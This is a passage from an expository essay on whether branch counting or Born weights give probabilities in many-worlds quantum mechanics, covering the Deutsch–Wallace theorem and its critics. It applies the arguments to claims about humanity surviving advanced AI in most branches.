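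Saunders agrees that the old ways of counting fail, but he finds it odd to say that there are a great many branches and that their number makes no sense. His solution borrows from Ludwig Boltzmann, a founder of the statistical theory of heat. In 1877 Boltzmann wanted to compare the number of ways a gas could be in each of two conditions. The positions and speeds of its molecules vary continuously, so both numbers are infinite. Boltzmann divided the possibilities into cells of equal volume and counted the cells. The count for each condition depends on the size of the cells, but the ratio between the two counts hardly does, provided the cells are small.

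Saunders does the same with the quantum state. He groups similar histories so that every group has the same amplitude, and treats each group as one branch. If each branch has weight 0.001, the detector produces 200 branches with a click and 800 with silence. If each has weight 0.000001, there are 200,000 and 800,000, so clicks make up 20% either way. The method works because the weights of decohered branches add up, so the number of equal branches for a result must be proportional to its total weight. Small rounding errors remain, but they shrink as histories get longer and can be divided more finely.

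The nine-way split also leaves this kind of count unchanged. If A and B each have 500 branches, the later measurement sorts A's 500 into nine groups of 55 or 56, and B still has 500 out of 1,000.

One objection is that Saunders assumes his conclusion by treating branches of equal amplitude as equally probable. He concedes that "there is something to this objection", but replies that amplitude determines how the quantum state divides into branches, unlike, for instance, the number of four-leaf clovers in each one. To justify treating equal amplitudes alike, he also relies on a symmetry argument from David Deutsch that became part of the Deutsch–Wallace theorem. He says amplitudes are squared because of how quantum mechanics measures the length of a state. With any other power, the theory would lose the idea of states being at right angles to each other, which it needs to separate branches.

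Another objection is that the rule looks tailor-made. Saunders replies that physicists were using it long before anyone worried about many-worlds. Max Planck adopted Boltzmann's method in 1900 to explain the radiation from hot objects, and Bose, Einstein and Dirac developed it in the 1920s. Planck discovered that his cells had to have a particular size, now called Planck's constant, which experiments could measure. But nobody has found a natural size for Saunders's branches, so the ratios are meaningful but there is still no answer to how many branches there are.

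Equal-amplitude counting may help to explain what probability is in a branching universe, and Saunders compares it to taking frequencies across worlds instead of over time. But it doesn't provide an independent way to calculate probabilities, because one has to know the weights to define the equal-amplitude branches, and counting those branches gives back the ratio of the weights.

### Survivors by number and by weight

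Suppose a single quantum event decides whether humanity survives advanced AI. The result that leads to survival has weight 0.01, and the result that leads to extinction has weight 0.99. If humanity survives, people run ten quantum experiments over the next year, each with two equally weighted results. If humanity goes extinct, nobody is left to run any.

| Method | Branches with survivors | Branches without | Survivors' share |
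|---|---|---|---|
| One branch per result, just after the event | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| One branch per recorded sequence of results, a year later | 1,024 | 1 | 99.9% |
| Equal shares at each split, a year later | 1,024, sharing 1/2 | 1, with 1/2 | 50% |
| Branches of equal weight, 0.0001 each | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| Born weight | – | – | 1% |

Someone who counted recorded results could truthfully report that humanity survives in more than 99% of worlds, and the figure would rise with every experiment. But each of those 1,024 branches has a weight of only about 0.00001. Including the branching caused by air, dust and sunlight wouldn't improve the count, because the lifeless Earth also keeps branching, and its number of branches depends on how finely one divides them.

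Only the 1% figure in the table matches how quantum events behave when physicists can repeat them. A detector whose click has weight 0.01 clicks about once in a hundred runs, no matter how many experiments people do after hearing it. *The Case for the Everett Multiverse* (2026) accordingly treats objective probabilities as squared amplitudes, or at least as determined by them. On this view, a writer who believes in many-worlds and says that humanity survives in most branches should mean that W, the survival weight, is above one half.

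The same applies to questions about what surviving worlds are like, such as the one posted on LessWrong in 2025. If worlds were counted by recorded results, the typical surviving world would be one whose inhabitants did a great many quantum experiments, because those worlds would be the most numerous. Estimating how humanity is likely to have survived requires the weights.

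## Why should a branch's weight act as a probability?

The frequencies that physicists observe match the weights of branches, not the number of branches. But that doesn't explain why a person should expect a heavy branch more than a light one when both are certain to exist. In the best-known answer, David Deutsch and David Wallace argue that anyone who bets sensibly in a branching universe has to treat weights as probabilities.

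### Two problems

Wallace (2002), in *Everettian Rationality*, divided the difficulty into two problems. The first, which he called the incoherence problem, is how a result can be uncertain at all if every result occurs. Someone who believes in many-worlds and understands the detector knows, before it runs, that one future listener will hear a click and another will hear silence. They seem to have nothing left to be unsure about, so it is hard to see what "a 20% chance of a click" could mean. The second, the quantitative problem, is why, if the phrase does mean something, the number should be the Born weight, 20%, rather than, say, 50%. Price (2008), in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, notes that critics of Everett raise one or both of these objections.

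Some of Everett's defenders think a person in this position can be uncertain after all. Wallace favours Saunders's idea that someone about to hear the detector should expect to become one of the future listeners, but not both, and can wonder which. Lev Vaidman, like Sebens and Carroll, places the uncertainty just after the branching, before the listener knows the result.

*Against Many Worlds* (2026) argues that physicists cannot instead add the Born rule to many-worlds as an extra law. A law about probabilities has to give the probability of something. The theory's basic description of the world is a quantum state that changes deterministically, and it contains nothing that could have a probability.

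A blunter reply is that weights already obey all the mathematical rules for probabilities, and nobody asks physicists to prove that the quantity they call mass really is mass. Wallace (2009), in *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions*, has some sympathy for this reply and adds that ordinary probability has the same gap. Most philosophers think that someone who knows a coin has a 20% chance of landing heads should be 20% confident of heads, a rule David Lewis named the Principal Principle, but they usually assume it without proof. Wallace thinks Everett's followers can do better than assume it.

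### Everett's argument from frequencies

In *"Relative State" Formulation of Quantum Mechanics* (1957), Everett wanted to recover the usual predictions without assuming the Born rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, he aimed to show that a typical observer's records would fit the standard statistics. To say what is typical, he needed a way to measure sets of branches.

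He looked for a measure that depends only on a branch's amplitude and that always gives a branch the same value as the sum of its successors' values. Only the squared amplitude works. For example, a branch of amplitude 1 that splits evenly in two has successors of amplitude 0.707. Their amplitudes add up to 1.41, but their squared amplitudes add up to 1, the same as the original branch's.

Everett then considered long runs of measurements. If a physicist runs the detector 100 times, branches in which it clicks between 15% and 25% of the time have about 83% of the weight. After 1,000 runs, they have more than 99.9%. As the number of runs grows, the weight of the branches outside this range shrinks towards zero.

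As Mandolesi explains, this argument is circular. After 1,000 runs the branches with the wrong statistics still exist, and they are the great majority by number. Their tiny total weight is a reason to ignore them only if weight already measures probability, which is what Everett needed to show. Letting the number of runs go to infinity doesn't help, because nobody makes infinitely many measurements, as Deutsch (1999) objects in *Quantum Theory of Probability and Decisions*. He adds that such arguments give no result for a single measurement. People who talk about surviving advanced AI also have a single event in mind, so a long-run argument would be of little use to them even if it worked.

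### Gleason's theorem

Also in 1957, the mathematician Andrew Gleason considered rules that give a probability to every possible result of every measurement on a quantum system. He proved that if the system has at least three distinguishable states, any such rule that meets two conditions is the Born rule for some quantum state. The first condition is additivity, which means that the probability of getting either of two incompatible results is the sum of their separate probabilities. The second is non-contextuality, which means that a result's probability doesn't depend on what else the experimenter measures at the same time.

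Zhang (2026), in *Summing to Uncertainty*, uses two simple rules to show that neither condition follows from the other:

- Give each of a measurement's N results the probability 1/N. The probabilities add up within each measurement, but a result's probability changes if the experimenter divides one of the other results more finely.
- Give each result of a two-way measurement the probability 1/4, and give "one or the other" the probability 1. These numbers don't depend on the context, but they don't add up.

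The 1/N rule is the simplest form of branch counting. Gleason's theorem therefore rules out branch counting by assumption, and someone who counts branches can reject that assumption.

Brown and Ben Porath (2020), in *Everettian probabilities, the Deutsch-Wallace theorem and the Principal Principle*, see non-contextuality as one of the theorem's two main weaknesses. The other is that it fails for systems with only two distinguishable states, such as the qubits in a quantum computer. In a two-state system each result belongs to only one complete measurement, so non-contextuality places no restriction on its probability. (Later mathematicians covered this case by considering a wider class of measurements.)

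Mandolesi points out that one cannot assume probabilities in many-worlds are non-contextual before explaining how they arise there. Gleason's theorem also does not solve the incoherence problem, because it assumes that results have probabilities and only derives what they must be.

### Probability as a guide to betting

Deutsch took the statement that a click has a probability of 20% to be about how a rational person would bet on the detector. He then tried to prove that such a person, if they believed the rest of quantum mechanics but had never heard of the Born rule, would bet as though the rule were true.

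This approach avoids much of the incoherence problem, because a person can decide whether to take a bet without being uncertain about anything. Suppose a bet pays five dollars if a particle's spin comes out up and costs five if it comes out down. Wallace argues that in a branching universe the person has to weigh the gain to their future selves in the "up" branches against the loss to those in the "down" branches. People in a single universe also bet on behalf of a future self. Having several future selves, each connected to the present person in the usual way, doesn't seem to be a reason to care less about them.

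To avoid assuming what he wanted to prove, Deutsch removed everything from the theory of rational choice that refers to probability. What remained included the requirement that preferences be transitive (someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C) and three rules about the value of bets:

- Two payoffs received separately are worth the sum of their values.
- Replacing part of a bet with something equally valuable doesn't change the value of the bet.
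- If a bet is worth some amount to the player, it is worth minus that amount to the banker, who pays whatever the player receives.

The value of a bet is the payoff a person would be just as happy to receive for certain. Payoffs are measured in utility, which is how much someone wants a thing, because money doesn't obey the first rule exactly. For example, a person can sensibly refuse to trade their house for a one-in-a-thousand chance of owning Microsoft.

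### The even bet

Suppose a quantum coin has two results, each with weight 1/2, and a bet on it pays 10 for heads and 2 for tails. Call the value of the bet V. If both payoffs were 12 lower, the bet would pay −2 for heads and −10 for tails, and it would be worth V − 12.

The banker in the original bet receives −10 for heads and −2 for tails, which is worth −V. The banker's bet and the lowered bet each have one branch that pays −2 and one that pays −10, all with the same amplitude. They differ only in which side of the coin goes with which payoff, so Deutsch treated them as the same. It follows that V − 12 = −V, so V is 6.

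That is the average of 10 and 2, so the person bets as if heads and tails each had a probability of 1/2. Deutsch reached this result without assuming any probabilities, which he called deriving "a 'tends to' from a 'does'". The argument wouldn't work for a coin with weights of 0.2 and 0.8, because lowering the payoffs would put −2 in the light branch and −10 in the heavy one, while the banker would have −10 in the light branch and −2 in the heavy one.

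Long before quantum mechanics, gamblers used symmetry to give each side of a fair die the same probability. But in a single universe only one side lands face up, so something about the throw must favour that side, and the gambler needs probabilities for the different ways of throwing the die. In many-worlds both results of the quantum coin occur, so nothing has to favour either. Wallace thinks this is the real reason the proof works. Deutsch's paper doesn't make clear that he is assuming many-worlds, and Wallace admits that the proof is suspect if only one result occurs.

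### From even bets to any weight

A bet with four equally weighted results is worth the average of its four payoffs, because one can build it by replacing each result of an even bet with another even bet. Deutsch started from this four-result case to value a bet with three equally weighted results.

Suppose a bet has three equally weighted results that pay 9, 0 and 0, and call its unknown value v. Add a fourth result with the same weight that pays v. The four-way bet is worth the average of its payoffs, (9 + v)/4. It can also be seen as a quantum event deciding whether you play the three-way bet or receive v. Both options are worth v, so the four-way bet is too. Solving v = (9 + v)/4 gives v = 3, the average of 9, 0 and 0.

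A bet with unequal weights can be valued by turning it into one with three equally weighted results. Suppose a bet pays 90 on a result with weight 2/3 and nothing on a result with weight 1/3. Now suppose the heavier branch also includes a side bet on an evenly weighted quantum coin, which wins 1 on heads and loses 1 on tails. The side bet is worth nothing, so it doesn't change the value of the whole bet. There are now three results, which pay 91, 89 and 0, and each has weight 1/3.

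The three results also have equal weights. The heavier branch had amplitude 0.816, and the even coin splits it into two branches, each with amplitude 0.816 × 0.707 = 0.577, the same as the lighter branch. The whole bet is therefore worth the average of 91, 89 and 0, which is 60, or two thirds of the prize. The side payments cancel out and are included only because the proof requires three different payoffs.

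The same method works for any fraction. For the detector, dividing the silent branch into four equal parts leaves five equal branches, one of them with a click, so a bet that pays 90 for a click is worth 18. These equal parts are much like the equal-weight branches that Saunders counts, and the betting argument gives a reason to treat them alike.

Some weights, such as 1/√2 (0.70710…), are not exact fractions. But giving the better payoff slightly more weight never makes a bet worth less. If a prize of 90 has this weight, the bet must therefore be worth at least 63.63, the value at weight 0.707, and at most 63.72, the value at weight 0.708. Closer fractions narrow the range, and only the weight times the prize lies within every range.

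### Wallace's axioms

Deutsch's proof tacitly assumes that a rational person doesn't care how a quantity is measured, as long as the payoffs are the same. Wallace calls this measurement neutrality, and he rebuilt the proof to derive it from a larger number of individually weaker assumptions.

The person in Wallace's version, whom he calls the agent, chooses between acts. An act covers everything from preparing a quantum system to measuring it and handing out rewards. Four of his axioms, the richness axioms, concern which acts are possible:

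- reward availability: in any branch, the agent can do something that gives all their future selves a particular reward;
- branching availability: the agent can split their branch into any number of branches, with any weights that add up to its own;
- erasure: the agent can get rid of the record of how they came by a reward, so that two branches with the same reward end up in the same quantum state;
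- problem continuity: if an act is possible, so is any act that is close enough to it.

The other six, the rationality axioms, concern the agent's preferences:

- ordering: the agent can rank the available acts, and the ranking is transitive;
- diachronic consistency: if the agent's future selves in every branch would prefer one way of continuing to another, the agent prefers it now;
- microstate indifference: the agent doesn't care about microscopic details that make no large-scale difference;
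- branching indifference: the agent doesn't care whether a branch splits if all the rewards stay the same;
- state supervenience: the agent's preferences depend only on the physical state that an act leads to, and not on how anyone describes the act;
- solution continuity: if the agent prefers one act to another, very small changes to either don't reverse the preference.

Wallace defends branching indifference on practical grounds. Nobody can control branching or say how many branches there are, so an agent who wanted more or fewer branches could not act on that preference.

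He defends diachronic consistency by arguing that acting takes time, and people can't carry out a plan if their later selves will want to undo it. There are exceptions, such as someone who asks a friend not to let them order another glass of wine after their second, but these are isolated lapses in a mostly consistent life. In many-worlds, people branch at least trillions of times a second, so a rule that set them against their future selves whenever they branched would make planning impossible. Mandolesi, however, denies that the axioms are requirements of rationality.

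### Where the axioms do their work

With an even quantum coin, bet A gives a reward for heads, and bet B gives the same reward for tails. After either bet, the agent's future selves can erase the record of how the coin landed, leaving one branch with a reward and one without. Since the two branches have equal weight, the final quantum state is the same whichever bet the agent took. By state supervenience, the agent is indifferent between A with erasure and B with erasure.

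Erasure makes no difference to the agent. The agent's future selves keep their rewards, so by branching indifference they don't care whether it happens. (Microstate indifference isn't enough here, because erasing a record may itself cause branching.) By diachronic consistency, the agent doesn't care either. Bet A is therefore as good as A with erasure, which is as good as B with erasure, which is as good as B. If the weights were 0.2 and 0.8, the final states would differ and the agent could prefer one of the bets.

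The 2/3 to 1/3 case uses the same axioms. Bet C gives a reward for a result with weight 2/3. Bet D is on a measurement with three results of weight 1/3 each, and gives the same reward for either of two of them. Wallace argues as follows that the agent must be indifferent between C and D.

| Step | Axiom |
|---|---|
| After C, the future self with the reward can split that branch into two halves of weight 1/3. | Branching availability |
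| That future self doesn't care whether the split happens. | Branching indifference |
| The agent, before the measurement, doesn't care either. | Diachronic consistency |
| C with the split and D can now lead to the same quantum state, once everyone has erased the records. | Erasure |
| The agent doesn't care which of the two bets led to that state. | State supervenience |
| C is as good as D. | Ordering |

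Someone who counts branches would disagree. If a bet gives a reward on one of two results, they value it at half the reward. If the future self with the reward then makes another two-way measurement, two of the three branches contain the reward, so they value the bet at two thirds of the reward. They therefore want their future self to make a measurement that this future self has no reason to care about. Branching indifference and diachronic consistency together rule out this preference.

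Another example, suggested by the philosopher Adam Elga, shows how much diachronic consistency demands. A student prefers physics to history, but would most like to study physics in half of the branches and history in the other half. Wallace asks what stops the student in a history branch from switching to physics, since this wouldn't harm the student in the physics branch. If she would switch, she violates diachronic consistency, because she wanted a plan that her future self would abandon. If she wouldn't, she prefers studying history because a quantum event selected it to studying physics despite that result. Studying history for that reason and simply studying history are then different rewards with different utilities, and her preferences agree with the Born rule.

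### From bets to the theorem

Wallace repeats these arguments to show that an agent must be indifferent between any two acts that give the same weight to each reward, regardless of how many branches there are or which results go with which rewards.

He then shows that an agent must give some importance, though perhaps very little, to any outcome whose weight isn't zero. Suppose an agent disregarded some outcome with weight 0.01. They would also have to disregard every other outcome with weight 0.01, whatever produced it. But they could divide their whole future into 100 such outcomes, and they would then care about nothing that happened in it.

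An agent must also prefer more weight on the better of two rewards. Suppose one bet gives a prize weight 0.6 and another gives it weight 0.5. The agent can arrange the bets so that they give the same reward everywhere except in an outcome of weight 0.1, where only the first bet gives the prize. Since the agent can't disregard that outcome, they must prefer the first bet.

Most decisions involve more than two possible rewards, and Wallace handles these with a standard method from decision theory. If someone might win a house, a car or nothing, for example, the method assigns a utility of 1 to winning the house and 0 to winning nothing. If the person is indifferent between the car for certain and a bet that gives the house with weight 0.3 and otherwise nothing, the car has a utility of 0.3.

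Suppose an act gives the house with weight 0.2, the car with weight 0.5 and nothing with weight 0.3. The future selves who get the car would be just as happy with the bet on the house, so by diachronic consistency the person can replace the car with that bet now. The house then has a total weight of 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.35. This is also the act's expected utility, the sum of each reward's utility times its weight. Any act with these three rewards reduces to a bet on the house in this way, and the person should prefer the act with the higher total.

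### What the theorem concludes

The result, known as the Deutsch–Wallace theorem, is that if an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, there is a way of assigning utilities to rewards such that the agent prefers one act to another exactly when its expected utility, calculated with Born weights, is higher. The utilities are fixed apart from the choice of a zero point and a unit. Someone who believes in many-worlds, knows the weights and accepts the axioms must therefore act as if the weights were probabilities. If a click has weight 0.2, they should accept a bet that pays 5 to 1 against it, in units of utility, and refuse one that pays 3 to 1. (The fair odds are 4 to 1.)

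An agent should base probabilities on weights relative to their own branch, however small that branch's weight is. Suppose the agent's branch has weight 0.01 and its successors in which the detector clicks have a total weight of 0.002. The agent should then treat the probability of a click as 0.002/0.01, or 20%. This is why the survival weight W is measured from a stated branch point.

The theorem concerns how people should act, and it doesn't make the universe random. Deutsch's rational bettor would deny that random processes occur. Deutsch and Wallace also disagree about what the theorem shows. As Brown and Ben Porath describe it, Deutsch thinks that probabilities come from the decisions of rational agents and don't exist independently of them. Wallace holds that the weights themselves are objective probabilities, because they play the part in rational decisions that objective probabilities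 should play. On his reading, the theorem is a step towards proving the Principal Principle. Brown and Ben Porath deny that it justifies the principle. They compare weights to banknotes, which are physical objects but count as money only because people treat them that way.

For forecasts about AI, a more serious limitation is that the theorem assumes the agent knows the quantum state of the universe, or at least of their own branch. Wallace calls this assumption "unrealistic but convenient", and adds that in practice it is enough to know the weight of each result. A physicist can calculate the weights of a detector's possible results from how they prepared the particle, and check them by repeating the experiment many times.

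According to Brown and Ben Porath, Wallace himself describes the theorem as "silent" on what an agent who doesn't know the weights should do. He extended his approach to such cases with a relative of Gleason's theorem, in which agents with non-contextual preferences behave as though they had assigned some quantum state to the system. But the extension doesn't determine which state. Someone who doesn't know whether a detector's click has weight 0.2 or 0.5 still needs a credence in each possibility, and has to base it on evidence about the detector.

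Anyone forecasting the outcome of AI is in a similar position, but with far less evidence. Nobody can calculate W from the quantum state of the Earth or run the arrival of advanced AI a thousand times to see how often humanity survives. If someone learned that W was 0.2, the theorem implies that they should plan as if humanity had a 20% chance. But the theorem gives forecasters no way to find W, and no reason to think that a 20% credence in survival is an estimate of it.

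## Do the derivations of the Born rule succeed?

Wallace's theorem follows from his axioms, apart from some slips in the proof. Mandolesi rebuilt the formal proof, found several problems and suggested repairs. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational person has to accept the axioms and, if so, whether that makes branch weights probabilities.

### The swapped bet

An early objection concerned Deutsch's proof that his even bet, which pays 10 for heads and 2 for tails, is worth 6. Barnum, Caves and colleagues (1999), in *Quantum Probability from Decision Theory?*, rewrote the proof in more explicit notation and found a step that Deutsch's notation had hidden. If V is the value of the bet and V′ is the value of the swapped bet, which pays 2 for heads and 10 for tails, Deutsch's rules about adding payoffs and changing places with the banker show only that V + V′ = 12. To conclude that V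 is 6, he also needs V = V′.

Without that extra assumption, very different rules fit. For example, if heads always occurred, V would be 10 and V′ would be 2, which also add up to 12. Barnum and colleagues thought Deutsch was relying on Laplace's principle that alternatives nobody can tell apart should have equal probabilities. To apply it here, one must already suppose that amplitudes have something to do with probability. If one also assumes V = V′ for a coin with unequal weights, every two-way bet is worth the plain average of its payoffs. Barnum's group suspected that this averaging rule met all of Deutsch's conditions, but one condition was too vague for them to check.

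Someone who believes in many-worlds can dismiss the rule that heads always occurs, because tails occurs too. In *Quantum Probability and Decision Theory, Revisited*, Wallace set out to make Deutsch's tacit assumptions explicit. Wallace's later axioms give V = V′ for equal weights, because the two bets can lead to the same quantum state, and they exclude the plain average for unequal weights. The objection therefore succeeds against Deutsch's original proof, but against Wallace's it only moves the argument to his axioms.

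Barnum and colleagues also pointed out that anyone whose preferences among bets are complete and transitive and satisfy a few other standard axioms already behaves as if they had probabilities. This result doesn't depend on quantum mechanics, and Wallace granted that Deutsch could not claim to have derived the concept of probability. The more modest claim is that the physics determines which probabilities a rational person should use.

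### Must a rational person ignore branching?

Branching indifference, the axiom that people don't care whether a branch splits if all the rewards stay the same, excludes branch counting. Mandolesi thinks Wallace's defence of it depends on two meanings of "reward". If a reward is something like cash, a quantum measurement doesn't change it, but the person might still care about the measurement. If "reward" covers everything the person cares about, indifference is true by definition, but Wallace still has to show that branching leaves rewards unchanged.

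Mandolesi adds that the failure of simple branch counting doesn't prove that every measure sensitive to branching fails. For example, someone might average the number of branches over a range of scales where it is fairly stable. Nobody has made such a measure work, and the known counting rules fail badly enough to make success unlikely. That is a good practical reason to ignore branching, but it doesn't show that taking branching into account is irrational.

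He also sees a conflict between erasure and the physics of branching. Branches stay separate because their surroundings, including air and light, keep traces of what happened. Erasure requires people to remove all those traces, so that two different histories end in exactly the same quantum state. A defender can reply that the two histories belong to alternative bets, only one of which the person takes, so no existing branches have to merge. But Wallace also assumes that a person's counterparts in different branches can act independently. If so, Mandolesi argues, two counterparts could perform the two erasures at once and end up in the same state. That is impossible, because two different states never become one under the Schrödinger equation.

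### Winners and losers who both exist

In many-worlds, unlike in an ordinary gamble, a person who wins has counterparts who lose. Price argued that a rational person might therefore care how goods are spread over their successors, much as a parent cares how they are spread over children. Expected utility can't represent this preference, because it values each branch separately and adds up the results.

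Mandolesi uses an example to show that the axiom at stake is diachronic consistency. Bet A, on an even quantum coin, pays $1,000 for heads and costs $100 for tails, and the person would gladly take it. Bet B pays $1,000 for heads and nothing for tails. Bet C is the same as B, except that the future self who gets tails then takes bet A. Since that future self would want A, the axiom requires the person to prefer C to B now.

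This is plainly right if outcomes are measured by weight. In C, $1,000 has weight 0.75 and a loss of $100 has weight 0.25, while in B, $1,000 and nothing each have weight 0.5. But someone who doesn't yet accept weights as a guide might object that both bets produce some future selves with $1,000, and C also produces some who lose $100. To prefer C, that person must think the extra winners make it better, which requires a way of measuring sets of branches.

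A good defense of the axiom is that the future self who gets tails has no money, and a rich counterpart they will never meet doesn't help them. Most people would find this convincing, but it is a view about how to value one's counterparts, and people can hold a different view without contradicting themselves.

David Albert, a philosopher of physics, made a related point with a deliberately silly rule that people should care about each branch in proportion to how fat they are in it, since there is more of them there. Everettians answer that body weight changes after the branching in a way that Born weights don't, so a person who followed the rule would keep revising their concern for the same branches and undoing earlier plans.

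Albert's deeper complaint is that advice about bets doesn't explain why detectors click as often as they do, which is what physicists want to know. Saunders restates the worry by asking how anyone's betting strategy could explain why a radium atom has the half-life it does. He replies that branch weights are features of the physical world whether or not anybody bets, and that the theorem has to explain only why they should guide decisions.

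### Kent's toy universes

In *One World Versus Many* (2010), the physicist Adrian Kent concluded that weights can exist without mattering to rational choice or to the testing of theories. In one of his imaginary universes, a computer runs a world in which pressing a button replaces that world with two successors, one with a 0 on a tape and one with a 1. The program attaches the number 0.2 to one successor and 0.8 to the other but never uses these numbers. Kent argued that inhabitants who knew about the numbers would have no reason to bet by them or to treat their tapes as evidence about them.

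Everettians can reply that amplitudes are more than labels, because they enter the Schrödinger equation and determine which alternatives cancel, and so which branches exist. But once two branches have separated, each develops almost exactly as it would if the other didn't exist, whatever its amplitude. A person would notice no difference between being in a branch of weight 0.2 and being in one of weight 0.8. Kent's comparison is therefore misleading about the weights before branching but fairly apt afterwards.

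### Does decoherence already assume the Born rule?

Wallace's axioms apply only if there are branches containing people who place bets, and he relies on decoherence to provide those branches. But physicists usually get separate histories from decoherence by neglecting small terms, on the grounds that what those terms describe is improbable. If that judgment relies on the Born rule, the argument is circular. In a passage that Saunders quotes, Kent says of one standard definition of these histories that "the ontology is *defined* by applying the Born rule".

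Mandolesi describes what might happen if we gave up probabilities. A wave function is almost nowhere exactly zero, so almost every large-scale history has some amplitude, including histories in which objects jump about and records change by themselves. If a tiny amplitude is no reason to disregard a branch, these histories matter as much as ordinary ones.

The same difficulty affects simple bets. Suppose an electron has been prepared so that its spin should come out up, and a bet pays $1,000 for up and costs $1,000,000 for down. No laboratory prepares an electron perfectly, so there will also be branches with "down", perhaps with a total weight of a billionth. A bettor who knows the Born rule can ignore them, but one still waiting for a proof of it knows only that some of their future selves will lose a million dollars.

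Saunders replies that the calculations require amplitudes but not probabilities. A physicist can say that the system's amplitude has a sharp peak that moves along a classical path, instead of saying that the system very probably follows that path. To find out whether a small term matters, the physicist can include the measuring device in the calculation and see whether the position of its pointer depends on the term.

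This is a good answer to the charge that decoherence makes no sense without probability, but a weaker reason for neglecting what lies far from the peaks, since many-worlds implies that people may exist there. Mandolesi considers counting only branches large enough to withstand interference from the others, but a world just above that threshold would fall below it after a few more quantum experiments. He also remarks that if we could neglect small amplitudes before proving the Born rule, Everett's much simpler argument from long runs would be enough to prove it. Everettians have no complete reply to this, though the amplitudes they need to neglect are usually far smaller than those of the results people bet on.

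### Not knowing which branch one is in

Lev Vaidman bases probability on a person's uncertainty about their own location rather than on betting. He imagined an experimenter who takes a sleeping pill before a quantum measurement and is moved, while asleep, to room A or room B depending on the result. After the measurement there are two experimenters. Each wakes with closed eyes and can reasonably wonder which room they are in, even if they know the entire quantum state. This self-locating uncertainty gives a clear meaning to "there is a 20% chance that I am in room A".

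The number still needs a justification. Sebens and Carroll found that treating all copies alike makes a click 50% likely, and they replaced that rule with a principle they call epistemic separability. Under this principle, a person's credence about where they are should not depend on what happens in distant parts of the universe. Suppose a faraway device has a record of the result and, if the detector stayed silent, rolls a four-sided quantum die. There are now five branches of equal weight, one with a click. Counting branches would lower the listener's credence in a click from 1/2 to 1/5 because of the distant roll. Under separability, the roll can't change the credence. Combined with a symmetry argument for giving branches of equal weight equal credence, this means the credence was 1/5 even before the roll.

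Critics question how long the uncertainty lasts. A click affects the ear and brain almost at once, so the two listeners may differ before either can wonder which one they are. The sleeping pill case avoids this problem, but real measurements rarely resemble it. Another problem is that someone deciding before the measurement has nothing to be uncertain about, because there is still only one of them. Saunders suggests that expecting to be uncertain may itself be a kind of uncertainty. Separability is also open to dispute. It is very plausible in a single world, but someone who thinks the number of their copies matters will see no reason to accept it.

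Saunders also proposes an account of uncertainty that doesn't require ignorance. People usually call an event uncertain when they can't prepare for that event alone and have to spread their resources over several possibilities. A person about to branch is in the same position. If a house will burn down in one branch and stay standing in the other, anything the owner does beforehand will affect both. It therefore makes sense for the owner to buy insurance, just as it would if only one outcome were going to happen and the owner didn't know which. This explains why someone who believes in many-worlds should hedge, but it doesn't show how much insurance to buy.

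### Zurek's swaps

Wojciech Zurek, a pioneer of decoherence theory, derived the Born rule from a symmetry that he called envariance, short for "environment-assisted invariance". Suppose a particle is in a superposition of red and blue with equal amplitudes, and its surroundings contain a record, R if it is red and B if it is blue. The argument has three steps:

- Red and R always occur together, so they are equally probable.
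- Someone now swaps the colours by acting only on the particle. Blue now occurs with R. Since nothing has happened to the record, R is as probable as before, so blue now has the probability that red had at the start.
- Someone then swaps the records by acting only on the surroundings. This restores the original state and leaves the particle alone, so the probability of blue doesn't change.

So blue is as probable as red in the original state. Zurek deals with unequal weights much as Deutsch did, by dividing the heavier result into equal parts, but with an extra system connected to the particle instead of a side bet. In *Everett and the Born Rule*, Rae works through a case with weights of 3/4 and 1/4. The extra system has three equally weighted states if the spin comes out up and one if it comes out down. That makes four equally weighted terms, three of them with "up", so "up" has a probability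 of 3/4.

The swaps show that results with equal amplitudes must have equal probabilities, provided that probabilities depend only on the quantum state and people can't change them by acting somewhere else. They don't explain why there should be probabilities at all if both results occur, so Zurek's argument addresses only the quantitative problem. The argument also has to carry the probabilities over from the experiment with the extra system to the same experiment without it. This is reasonable if only one result occurs, because the particle has already come out up or down and connecting it to something else doesn't change which. In many-worlds, the extra system can increase the number of branches, so someone who assigns probabilities by counting branches would reject the step. Rae argues more generally that derivations of this kind contain an assumption that is natural in the Copenhagen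 interpretation but a major extra postulate in Everett's.

### How much to care

Hilary Greaves, a philosopher at Oxford, accepts that a person who knows the quantum state has nothing left to be uncertain about. On her account, weights measure how much the person should care about each successor. Someone about to run the detector should give a fifth of their concern to the successor who hears a click. They will then act exactly as if they were 20% confident of a click.

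This "caring measure" avoids the incoherence problem, because caring about several future people doesn't require ignorance. But it makes it harder to explain why everyone should use the same weights. People differ in how much they care about their distant relatives, and we don't usually call them irrational for it. Greaves can appeal to the Deutsch–Wallace axioms to justify the weights, but then the objections to those axioms apply to her account too.

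### Is there a chance for credence to match?

Brown and Ben Porath reject Wallace's and Saunders's view that the theorem justifies the Principal Principle, partly because they doubt that there are objective chances for credences to match. They agree that some processes in nature have stable frequencies. For example, by combining counts of decaying atoms from several laboratories, physicists estimate the half-life of carbon-14 at 5,700 years, give or take 30. Philosophers often assume that a chance lies behind such counts before they have worked out what a chance is. Brown and Ben Porath compare this with treating time as a thing in itself just because one way of measuring it makes the laws of physics simplest. On their view, the theorem concerns how to bet and doesn't reveal a chance for the bets to match.

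Saunders argues that single-world theories of chance are in a worse position. Suppose a coin's chance of heads is the frequency of heads among all its tosses, past and future. If the coin is tossed 100 times in total and lands heads 50 times, its chance of heads is 1/2. After 50 tosses, 25 of them heads, there is a small chance that the other 50 will all be heads. But if that happened, the frequency would be 75%, and the chance would never have been 1/2. David Lewis struggled with this problem, known as undermining. In many-worlds, the weights at a branching depend only on the quantum state at that time, so later results can't change them.

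This is a real but limited advantage. It shows that weights have several of the features people expect of chances, but no one has to be guided by them as a result. Brown and Ben Porath could accept all of it and still say that only the betting makes the weights probabilities.

### Finite frequentism

Saunders has since tried to derive probabilities from frequencies. In *Finite frequentism explains quantum probability*, he takes the probability of a result to be its relative frequency among the branches of equal amplitude that exist at a given moment. Frequentists have long had the problem that frequencies depend on which collection of cases they count. Saunders faces it too, because the quantum state can be divided into branches of equal amplitude in countless ways, and he has to show that they all give the same frequencies.

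He first considers the alternative of dividing the possible configurations into cells of equal volume and counting the cells with non-zero amplitude. Suppose there are three such cells, so that each has probability 1/3. If we redraw the boundary between the second and third, and all of their amplitude falls on one side of it, we count only two cells. The first then has probability 1/2, even though neither that cell nor the quantum state has changed.

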